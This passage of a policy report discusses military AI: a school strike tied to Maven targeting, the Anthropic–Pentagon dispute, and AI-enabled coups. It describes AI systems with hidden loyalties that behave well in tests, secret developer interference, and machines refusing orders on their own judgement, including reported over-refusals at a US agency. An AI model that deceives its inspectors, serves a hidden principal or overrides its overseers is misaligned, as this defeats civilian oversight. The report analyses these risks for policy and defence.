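| Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence | Anonymous officials |
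| No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site | Anonymous officials |
| Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself | No public evidence |

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to Gizmodo, officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error probably was. This could be consistent with the later accounts, because the human error may have been trusting the software. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff treated the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was current, much as Skitka's students did.

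The 2019 note was stored in a system not connected to the targeting database, as Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* explains. Reviewers would not have found it by spending longer on the assembled file. A recent photograph might have shown them that the site was a school, since images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and children's play markings.

Speed probably mattered too. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and people familiar with the inquiry said Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The administration set that pace by ordering an overwhelming assault. Software may have contributed mainly by making the order feasible, and investigators looking for a malfunction would not find that.

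### Cuts to the staff who check for civilians

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce harm to civilians. The plan would give reviewers some of the independent evidence they need. Specialists would study where civilians lived and worked, "red teams" would challenge the identification of targets, and staff would learn to recognise their own biases.

In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline at the end of September 2025. Progress had been reasonable until February 2025, when seven objectives were mostly complete. That month the acting head of policy and the army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the Pentagon to operate. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the programme shrank as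 staff left or moved to other work, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian-harm incidents.

The inspector general also blamed earlier delays on slow hiring and on a steering committee that took until December 2024 to say which offices were responsible for which actions. The Joint Staff disputed several of these findings but, according to the inspector general, offered no new evidence.

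The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with the law, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that the Pentagon needed one. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the army's leader that the service was breaking the law. The center's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" because it understated the damage.

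Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, drawing on reporting by ProPublica, says that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, with a handful of posts restored for the operations in Iran. These cuts made it more likely that the check would be missed. The evaluation covered the plan rather than the Minab strike, so it cannot show that the cuts caused the deaths.

### Better software and stronger institutions

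The military has good reasons to want these systems. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said they help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If a mobile launcher drives away while staff are still comparing spreadsheets, it may fire on a city an hour later. Software can also compare every new image of a site with the old ones, which no staff could do for thousands of buildings.

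The software's accuracy matters a great deal. In the earlier illustration, if 2 per cent of recommendations were wrong instead of 10 per cent, the hurried reviewer would approve about 1.3 wrong targets an hour, fewer than eight careful reviewers together would approve using the less accurate software. But outsiders rarely learn how accurate a system is. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then.

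After Minab, Palantir added tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such tools are useful if they use evidence that the first recommendation lacked, but a second AI system does not necessarily provide a useful check. Months after the strike, the testing company Vals asked several general-purpose models to mark military targets on satellite images of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025. The images showed the wall around the school. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The test used a simplified scenario and is not evidence of how the real strike happened.

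The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that military automation depends on strong institutions. Commercial AI succeeds where data is plentiful, conditions are stable and a system can practise the same task many times. War is rare and confusing, and the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour. An army that wants AI to work therefore needs a larger organisation around it, including people to maintain data, repair software and reconcile conflicting records. Lindsay expects AI to make armies more complicated to run, whereas many enthusiasts expect it simply to replace staff.

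He repeats a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the programme's software under realistic conditions before it had to work. Military software usually became reliable because programmers fixed it in the field, and a nuclear attack would leave no time for that.

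Lindsay also joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, which looks too sceptical after the opening day of the Iran war. His main argument has held up better. If the officials' account is correct, the American military had the image, the analyst's observation and very fast software, but had not connected them or kept enough people to notice.

### What elected overseers would need

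In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. Most of the witnesses' proposals were about information Congress does not get.

Investigators need logs that record what the software recommended, which data it used, what the reviewer opened, how long she took and what she decided. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation.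 Even when investigators can't reconstruct this, a log would at least show what the reviewer saw.

An approval rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who accepts 99 of every 100 may have caught the only error, but if ten were wrong, the reviewer approved at least nine of them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called for reviews after operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly. The Pentagon could also plant known errors in exercises and count how many its reviewers catch, as airports test their staff by adding fake weapons to X-ray images.

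Overseers also need to see the rules on how much civilian harm is acceptable. Feldstein pointed out that if commanders decide a certain number of civilian deaths is tolerable for a type of target, the software works within that limit. Every reviewer could then follow the rules while elected leaders did not know how many deaths they allowed. The officers who described Lavender said their army had at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The army disputed this too. Legislators need to see such numbers to judge them, though they may have to debate them in secret.

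Logs, error rates and harm limits are mostly classified, so committees need a right to see the strike files as well as a summary. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March 2026 whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon disclose whether AI contributed to each incident in the annual report on civilian casualties that the law already requires.

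Both chambers' defence bills would force the Pentagon to release the Minab report to Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House version sets a deadline of 30 days after the Pentagon completes its investigation. Officials told Bloomberg in October that the investigation had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. If the Pentagon decides when its own investigation is complete, it can delay the deadline for as long as it likes.

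## AI companies as suppliers: who sets the limits on military use

Private companies build most of the AI that armed forces use. A company that trains an AI model can affect what an army does with it by choosing the training data, deciding which requests the model should refuse, and writing conditions into the contract. The company may also control updates, and it has usually seen more of the model's failures than any customer has.

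Arms makers have always known more about their products than the officers who buy them, but a tank manufacturer doesn't normally restrict which battles its tanks can be used in. An AI developer has more reason to set limits, because the same model can summarise a report, help plan a raid or search through citizens' messages, and the developer may object to only one of these uses.

The developer therefore becomes another agent in the chain of delegation. Unlike a general, it has not sworn to obey anyone, and it owes the government only what the law and its contract require.

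### Expertise and control

Governments want suppliers that are both highly skilled and easy to control. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that governments cannot maximize both. Strict rules and close supervision make a company less useful, while a company left alone may neglect what the government needs or build things the government does not want. A government that does the work itself avoids this problem but loses the company's expertise.

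Rapid technical change makes governments depend more on companies, and rivalry with another power makes governments want more control over those companies. Johansen and Kruck test this idea against the history of American autonomous weapons.

| Period | Technical change | Rivalry with China | Main method of control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Joint research with companies | A cheap loitering weapon, which the Pentagon abandoned |
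| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Light rules and self-regulation | Prize contests for driverless vehicles |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Building expertise inside government | A planned combat drone that the navy turned into a refuelling aircraft |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Strict rules for companies | Growing use of commercial drone technology |

Military spending is one measure of the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States spent about seven times as much as China in 2010 but 3.7 times as much in 2015. Measures of technical change include patents and computing power. AI patents rose by 62.7 per cent from 2021 to 2022.

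Officials were dissatisfied with each method. The army treated Boeing almost as a partner in its Future Combat Systems programme, found the company hard to oversee, and eventually cancelled the programme. When the Pentagon then tried to build up its own expertise, it struggled to hire people whom technology companies also wanted.

The four periods were less distinct than they appear in the table. Johansen and Kruck place Directive 3000.09 in the period of building expertise inside government, although the directive is a set of rules issued in 2012. The patent counts cover AI in general, so they are weak evidence about weapons. The trade-off is more convincing than the sequence of periods, because officials had trouble both when they relied on companies and when they tried to do without them.

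A defence secretary's control over companies is different from democratic control. Even if he could make every supplier obey, someone would still need to check his orders.

### The Anthropic contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed, based mostly on undisputed facts.

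In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model running on government systems. To update Claude, it had to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies tested before use.

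In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Engineers can test that claim, and it may stop being true as models improve. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but his main point about surveillance was a political judgement about what the law ought to allow. A developer's expertise carries no special weight on that question, just as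 a general's carries none on whether a war is worth its casualties.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

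Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, while accepting that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

### The sanctions

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

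Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in his four-page memo justifying the designation. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

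This record makes it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Claude's terms ruled out things they might need to do, which was a better reason not to want it. That would explain cancelling the contract, but not banning a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

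| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

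In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and its right to a hearing before punishment. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that her permanent injunction against that designation and the related agency bans remains in force.

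The appeals court had shown caution in April, when it declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

In September the D.C. Circuit majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

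The refusals seem to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin discussed. Staff there were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government had also dropped its original claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

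The two courts reached incompatible conclusions about the Pentagon's main motive, though they could both be right about what each law covers, because the laws are worded differently. The majority's worry is partly reasonable, since soldiers can die if a model refuses a task during an operation, whatever its developer intended. But every AI developer trains its own model, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that officials may now be able to use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose terms conflict with the government's demands.

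On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December 2026, so the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts.

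The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude in the meantime. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to move all classified AI work to other models by that month. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

### What other developers accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance. It also said the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the models from the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this arrangement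 "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends on government rules, including Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place if the directive changed. But OpenAI, by its own account, kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, so a supplier can accept a broader contract and still have more practical influence over how the military uses its product.

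Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Most of these contracts are not public, so it is hard to tell how much the other developers' terms differ from Anthropic's.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case is that voters chose the president and Congress, and nobody voted for Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Civilians' right to be wrong would be much weaker if a supplier could overrule them. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a company barred its model from being used to defend an ally because its staff opposed the war.

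Michael adds that if Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development, weapons makers, who make up much of the Pentagon's supply chain, cannot use its models for their main work.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that declining to sell is not disobedience, because a company agrees only to what is in its contract, while a commissioned officer agrees to follow lawful orders. A developer that knows its model fails at a task should also be free to say so and to withhold the model from that task, even if officials are impatient to use it. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among the former officials who supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

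"Any lawful use" puts a lot of trust in the executive, whose lawyers make the initial decision about what is lawful, but a company's refusal protects the public only if no competitor agrees to do the work.

A law passed by Congress would fill much of that gap, because it would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Congress could decide whether AI has made surveillance law out of date, instead of leaving that to Amodei or Hegseth, and voters could remove the members who wrote the law. But Congress may take years to act, or never act, and its bills on autonomous weapons are still pending. It could also vote to permit what Anthropic refused to support. Anthropic could still decline the work, but it would then have a weaker claim to be protecting democracy by doing so.

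### Open refusal and secret interference

Whether a supplier undermines civilian control depends mainly on what officials know and when they know it.

| What the company does | What the government can do | Compatible with civilian control? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sign a contract | Buy elsewhere or build its own model | Yes |
| Sells under limits stated in advance | Accept them, negotiate or walk away | Yes |
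| Trains the model to refuse some tasks and says which | Test the refusals and plan around them | Yes, if the testing is good |
| Must approve particular uses during an operation | Wait, or manage without the model | No, if troops depend on the answer |
| Secretly alters or disables the model | Nothing, until someone notices | No |

In the first three cases, elected leaders can still carry out their policy by other means, though it may cost more or take longer. After signing a contract, the government should keep to its limits or renegotiate them openly.

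The fourth case came up in the dispute when Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Allowing exceptions is more flexible than a flat ban, but a company that could approve one attack and forbid another would hold a power that belongs to elected leaders and their commanders. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but he did not identify anything the company did to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

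Secret interference by a developer is worse than an officer's slow-rolling of orders, because one hidden change could affect every unit that uses the model. It would be wrong even if the developer had a good cause, because voters and courts cannot review a decision they don't know about. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might interfere before delivery by secretly training its own moral views into Claude. Any developer could in principle do this, and hidden loyalties would be much more dangerous in AI systems that replaced soldiers. Nothing in the California record suggests that Anthropic had done it or planned to.

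Officials therefore have good reason to encourage suppliers to state their limits. Punishing a company that stated them openly may teach others to keep quiet about their doubts.

### Reducing dependence on one company

A government that owned its models would not have to accept anyone else's terms. But it would have to pay for computing power and staff, and Johansen and Kruck's history suggests that it would struggle to keep up with industry, which produced more than 70 per cent of the large general-purpose models released in 2023. Its engineers could also build in flaws or biases, and they might find it harder than an outside company would to object in public.

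A cheaper option is to keep a copy of a private company's model on government systems, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. The developer cannot switch that copy off, but it becomes outdated as newer models appear.

Using several suppliers gives each one less power. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25 per cent. But both might object to the same use or rely on the same cloud company, which would make the chance higher. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, so its concerns were not unique to one firm. A second supplier is also of little use in a crisis if switching takes months, and the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

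Contracts can cover part of the delay in switching suppliers by requiring a supplier to give notice before it withdraws and to keep the service running during the switch. They can also require it to disclose known failures and refusals. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept Anthropic's terms.

Independent testing is useful whoever owns the model. Testers could check whether Claude, or a rival model supplied on broader terms, is reliable enough for a particular weapon, so nobody would have to take Amodei's or Hegseth's word for it. As with the patrol drone, rare faults can take thousands of trials to find. Testers are even less likely to find behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. The Pentagon has also been cutting its operational testing office.

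Having several suppliers and good testing would make the Pentagon less dependent on any one company. A president could also more easily replace a supplier that objects to domestic surveillance with one that does not, which would leave Congress and the courts to set the limits.

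## Replacing soldiers with AI: loyalty, refusal and the risk of a coup

A president with compliant AI suppliers still needs soldiers to carry out an unlawful order, and a general needs them to overthrow the president. Any of those soldiers might refuse, stall or warn someone.

Civilians can also refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Senior generals would not order their men to fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, workers held a general strike, and he gave up after four days.

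Refusal does not always work that well. In October 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than do it, but the next official in line obeyed. Public outcry then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Sometimes an army doesn't refuse at all, as when Peru's army backed Fujimori in 1992. Officers can also use their freedom to stall a lawful policy they dislike.

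If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would not need these people to agree.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes this danger in detail. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They wrote that this was far beyond existing systems, though many researchers and company leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. AI has since advanced quickly, though much faster in software than in robotics.

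Under these assumptions, a leader could openly make an automated army loyal to himself. Forethought describes how an army might become loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. During a confrontation with a rival power, the army hurries to buy robots, and the president insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the president but don't specify which takes priority if the two conflict. If the president later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

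An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone, such as an executive at the company that built it, behaving properly in tests and serving that person later. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, though in 2025 the deception was still basic and easy to discover. The danger would grow if AI did most of the work of building new AI, because a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors with few people watching.

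A small group of officials or executives might instead keep the most capable AI for themselves. If their systems were far better than anyone else's, they could outmanoeuvre their political opponents or take over the state's military machines.

Replacing many people with copies of one AI system also changes the odds that a self-coup succeeds. Suppose the president needs ten battalion commanders, each with an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all ten obey only about 11 per cent of the time. If ten copies of one AI system command the battalions, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all ten obey is close to 80 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, as Singh emphasises, so the true difference would be smaller. But ten copies of a system that reliably refused would protect better against a coup than ten nervous officers.

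In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson suggests that secretly controlling a tenth of a military's robots could be enough for a coup if the designers of the rest had programmed them to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He thinks American soldiers are very unlikely to help a president seize power because they are loyal to the Constitution, but that current law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to follow the president. Directive 3000.09 does not resolve that legal question, because it deals mainly with whether a weapon attacks the right targets.

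Machines also have no career or freedom to lose. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that are loyal to their superiors and take the law into account only when breaking it might get those superiors into trouble. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies this idea to a hypothetical case from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's 2024 Supreme Court dissent. She warned that the majority had made a president immune from prosecution even for ordering navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. The commandos could still go to prison, which gives them a personal reason to refuse as well as a duty, while AI commandos would have only the reasons their designers had given them.

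### What an automated army would still need

AI now mostly replaces desk work in armies, and Maven has already cut the number of analysts and planners needed for targeting. *90 Second War*, published on The Cove, an Australian Army professional website, infers that a commercial AI model condensed intelligence for commanders during an American operation, though the model's exact role is secret. Analysts and planners might notice that an operation is unlawful, so replacing them already removes some people who might object.

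Machines have replaced far less of the physical work. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only flying drones and ground robots, but people steered the machines remotely. No army is known to have machines that could search a parliament, guard prisoners and hold a city for a week without soldiers.

Drones also need people to repair them, charge them, load their ammunition and keep their communications working, and officers have to assign their missions. Any of these people could in principle refuse, but a technician who charges a drone may not know that it will be used to surround parliament. Even if support workers did refuse, the drones might already have enough power and ammunition to complete the coup, whereas the strike against Kapp took days to succeed. Support workers are therefore better placed to defeat a long occupation than a sudden seizure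 of power.

Forethought replies that advanced AI would eventually do this work too, so strikes might achieve little. That follows from the assumptions, but it describes a late stage of automation. Until then, a leader who wanted a robot army would still depend on thousands of mechanics and suppliers, many of them outside the armed forces.

Automation could also make a military coup harder. A general with few soldiers has few people to lead against the government, and a ministry that controls the machines' software could lock out a rebel commander, as locks on nuclear weapons can. This may appeal to rulers who distrust their officers. An article in War on the Rocks interprets China's purges of its high command as a sign of such distrust, and its turn to AI as a sign of hope that machines will make up for unreliable commanders. Yet the Chinese army's newspaper published 153 articles in 2025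 insisting that human commanders have the final say over operations that use AI, up from 45 in 2018. These articles show what the party wants officers to read, which may differ from what its software allows.

An established democracy would be in more danger if it took the means of a coup from its generals and gave them to its president. Military coups are already very rare in such countries, while elected leaders do sometimes dismantle the checks on their own power, as Davidson says happened in Venezuela. A country whose officers keep overthrowing elected governments might reasonably judge differently, but it would probably have to buy its AI abroad and trust the seller.

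### Dividing control of the machines

Forethought recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. One way is to keep the existing ranks, with many junior officers each in charge of a few machines, so that a general who wants a large force has to persuade all of them. Another is to let large groups of machines operate together but require several officials to approve their orders, and perhaps let a court veto unlawful ones. Either method slows decisions, and an enemy could exploit the delay. Governments could keep approvals quick for shooting down missiles but require more approvals before machines enter a capital.

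Using several suppliers makes a hidden loyalty less useful. In the earlier illustration, if three unrelated systems shared the ten battalions and each had an 80 per cent chance of obeying the president, the chance that all ten would obey would fall from 80 to about 51 per cent. This works only if the systems really are unrelated, and three contractors that all design their robots with the same company's AI could all pass on the same flaw.

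Independent inspectors could look for hidden loyalties before an army buys an AI system. A disloyal system would behave well during the inspection, so watching its behaviour is not enough. Forethought wants inspectors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and the code used to train it. Companies will resist sharing their most valuable secrets, and inspectors might still miss a hidden loyalty if their own AI is weaker than the developer's.

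An emergency off-switch would offer some protection if inspectors failed. Forethought suggests a simple, hard-coded switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. But whoever controls the switch could disable the army during a coup of their own, so control of it must be divided in the same way as control of the weapons.

More speculatively, Forethought proposes that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to handle any human uprising. This would preserve the hesitation among soldiers that helped South Korea's parliament in 2024. It would also put soldiers and police at greater risk when they face violent people. A president might try to evade the rule by describing opponents as foreign agents. The rule also works only if the country keeps enough human soldiers for domestic emergencies. A ban on shooting would not stop machines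 from watching citizens or blocking their way, so lawmakers would need to cover those uses too.

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may also be strong enough to remove the safeguards. Forethought answers that some plotters are opportunists who would not try if power were harder to take, and that a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. The second point looks weaker now that the Pentagon has rejected Anthropic's limits and replaced the company. A reader commenting on the online forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups* added that leaders might install their own allies as supervisors and call it a precaution. A legislature can make the safeguards harder to remove by writing them into law and giving the opposition some of the inspectors' posts.

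### Machines that obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in high-stakes government work to refuse illegal orders but otherwise serve their superiors loyally. They do not favour simply banning such agents, because government would lose useful services, officials may need trusted AI to monitor other AI, and foreign rivals might use them anyway.

The law currently imposes duties only on people and organisations, so a machine cannot break it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for existing parallels, including one in Spanish law. To enforce the idea, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only after officials prove by a specified test that the agents follow the law.

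The idea of law-following AI is still at an early stage. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats "legal alignment", the study of whether and why AI agents should obey the law, as an emerging field. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to state a consensus.

Current AI models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, but the law is often unclear when an order arrives. When Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles in June 2025, a district judge and an appeals court soon disagreed about whether he had the power to do so. A machine designed to follow the law, if ordered to guard a federal building there, would have had to obey or refuse without a settled answer on whether the deployment was legal.

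Forethought considers three ways for a machine to handle unclear rules, and finds a danger in each. It could follow what the people who wrote its rules intended, but they might have hidden intentions. It could defer to a committee or court, but that body could issue an absurd ruling and have an army to enforce it. Or it could interpret the text itself, but it might act on a loophole that no sensible person would accept.

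Based on the law for soldiers, a more modest rule could have a machine refuse only obviously criminal orders, such as firing on peaceful protesters, and pass doubtful ones to a named officer who would answer for the decision. A plotter could still deceive the machine by telling it that the people inside a parliament were terrorists, since it usually has less information about recent events than a soldier does. Soldiers outside Seoul's parliament, by contrast, could see legislators climbing the fences.

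A machine that refuses orders may itself be outside civilian control. If its developer decides which orders it will refuse, a company gains a veto over elected leaders. If the machine decides, nobody whom voters can remove has made the decision. A wrong refusal in battle could also kill soldiers who were relying on the machine.

These are good reasons to reject a machine that follows its own conscience, but weaker reasons to reject limits that a legislature has enacted, testers have checked and commanders know in advance. In a democracy the president has to obey the law too, so a machine that refuses an order to commit a crime is following the legislature's instruction over the president's. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch might be an obstacle in the United States, although they think there are good arguments that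 it is not.

*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes proposals for "rebel agents" that refuse some orders and explain why, which would let a superior check their reasons. If the refusal was a mistake, an officer could give the task to soldiers and answer to a court for doing so. In an army without soldiers, the machine's refusal would be final unless someone rewrote its software, and whoever could do that would effectively command the army. Changing the rules on refusal should therefore require at least as many approvals as using the machines.

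### The Thompson drone

On 16 March 1968, while Lieutenant Calley's company was killing villagers at My Lai, Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter to help the survivors. Calley told him to mind his own business. Thompson told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the people he was trying to rescue, but no one fired. Thompson reported the killing to his superiors, and the commander of the operation ordered the troops to stop.

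Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, ask whether a drone could do the same. Their imagined "Thompson drone" would fly above an attack, recognise civilians and speak to the soldiers below. Such a drone was not possible when they wrote, but they thought it increasingly plausible. They distinguish between a tool that does a narrow task, a coach that questions soldiers' aims but that soldiers can ignore, and an enforcer that they cannot ignore.

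| What the drone does | Can the soldiers ignore it? | Likely cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tells them that it sees civilians and urges them to stop | Yes | Hesitation, possibly under fire |
| Reports them to headquarters | Yes, but they may have to explain themselves | An unnecessary inquiry |
| Refuses to fire its own weapons | Yes, if they can manage without it | Lost support in a fight |
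| Threatens to shoot them | No | Dead soldiers |

False alarms could be common because massacres are rare. Suppose these drones watch 10,000 attacks, ten of which involve serious crimes. They detect nine of the ten but also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the lawful attacks, so only nine of their roughly 109 alarms are correct. If the drones only report suspected crimes, investigators have to review about 109 recordings to find nine crimes, which is well worth doing. But if they shoot instead, they will attack their own side by mistake about a hundred times.

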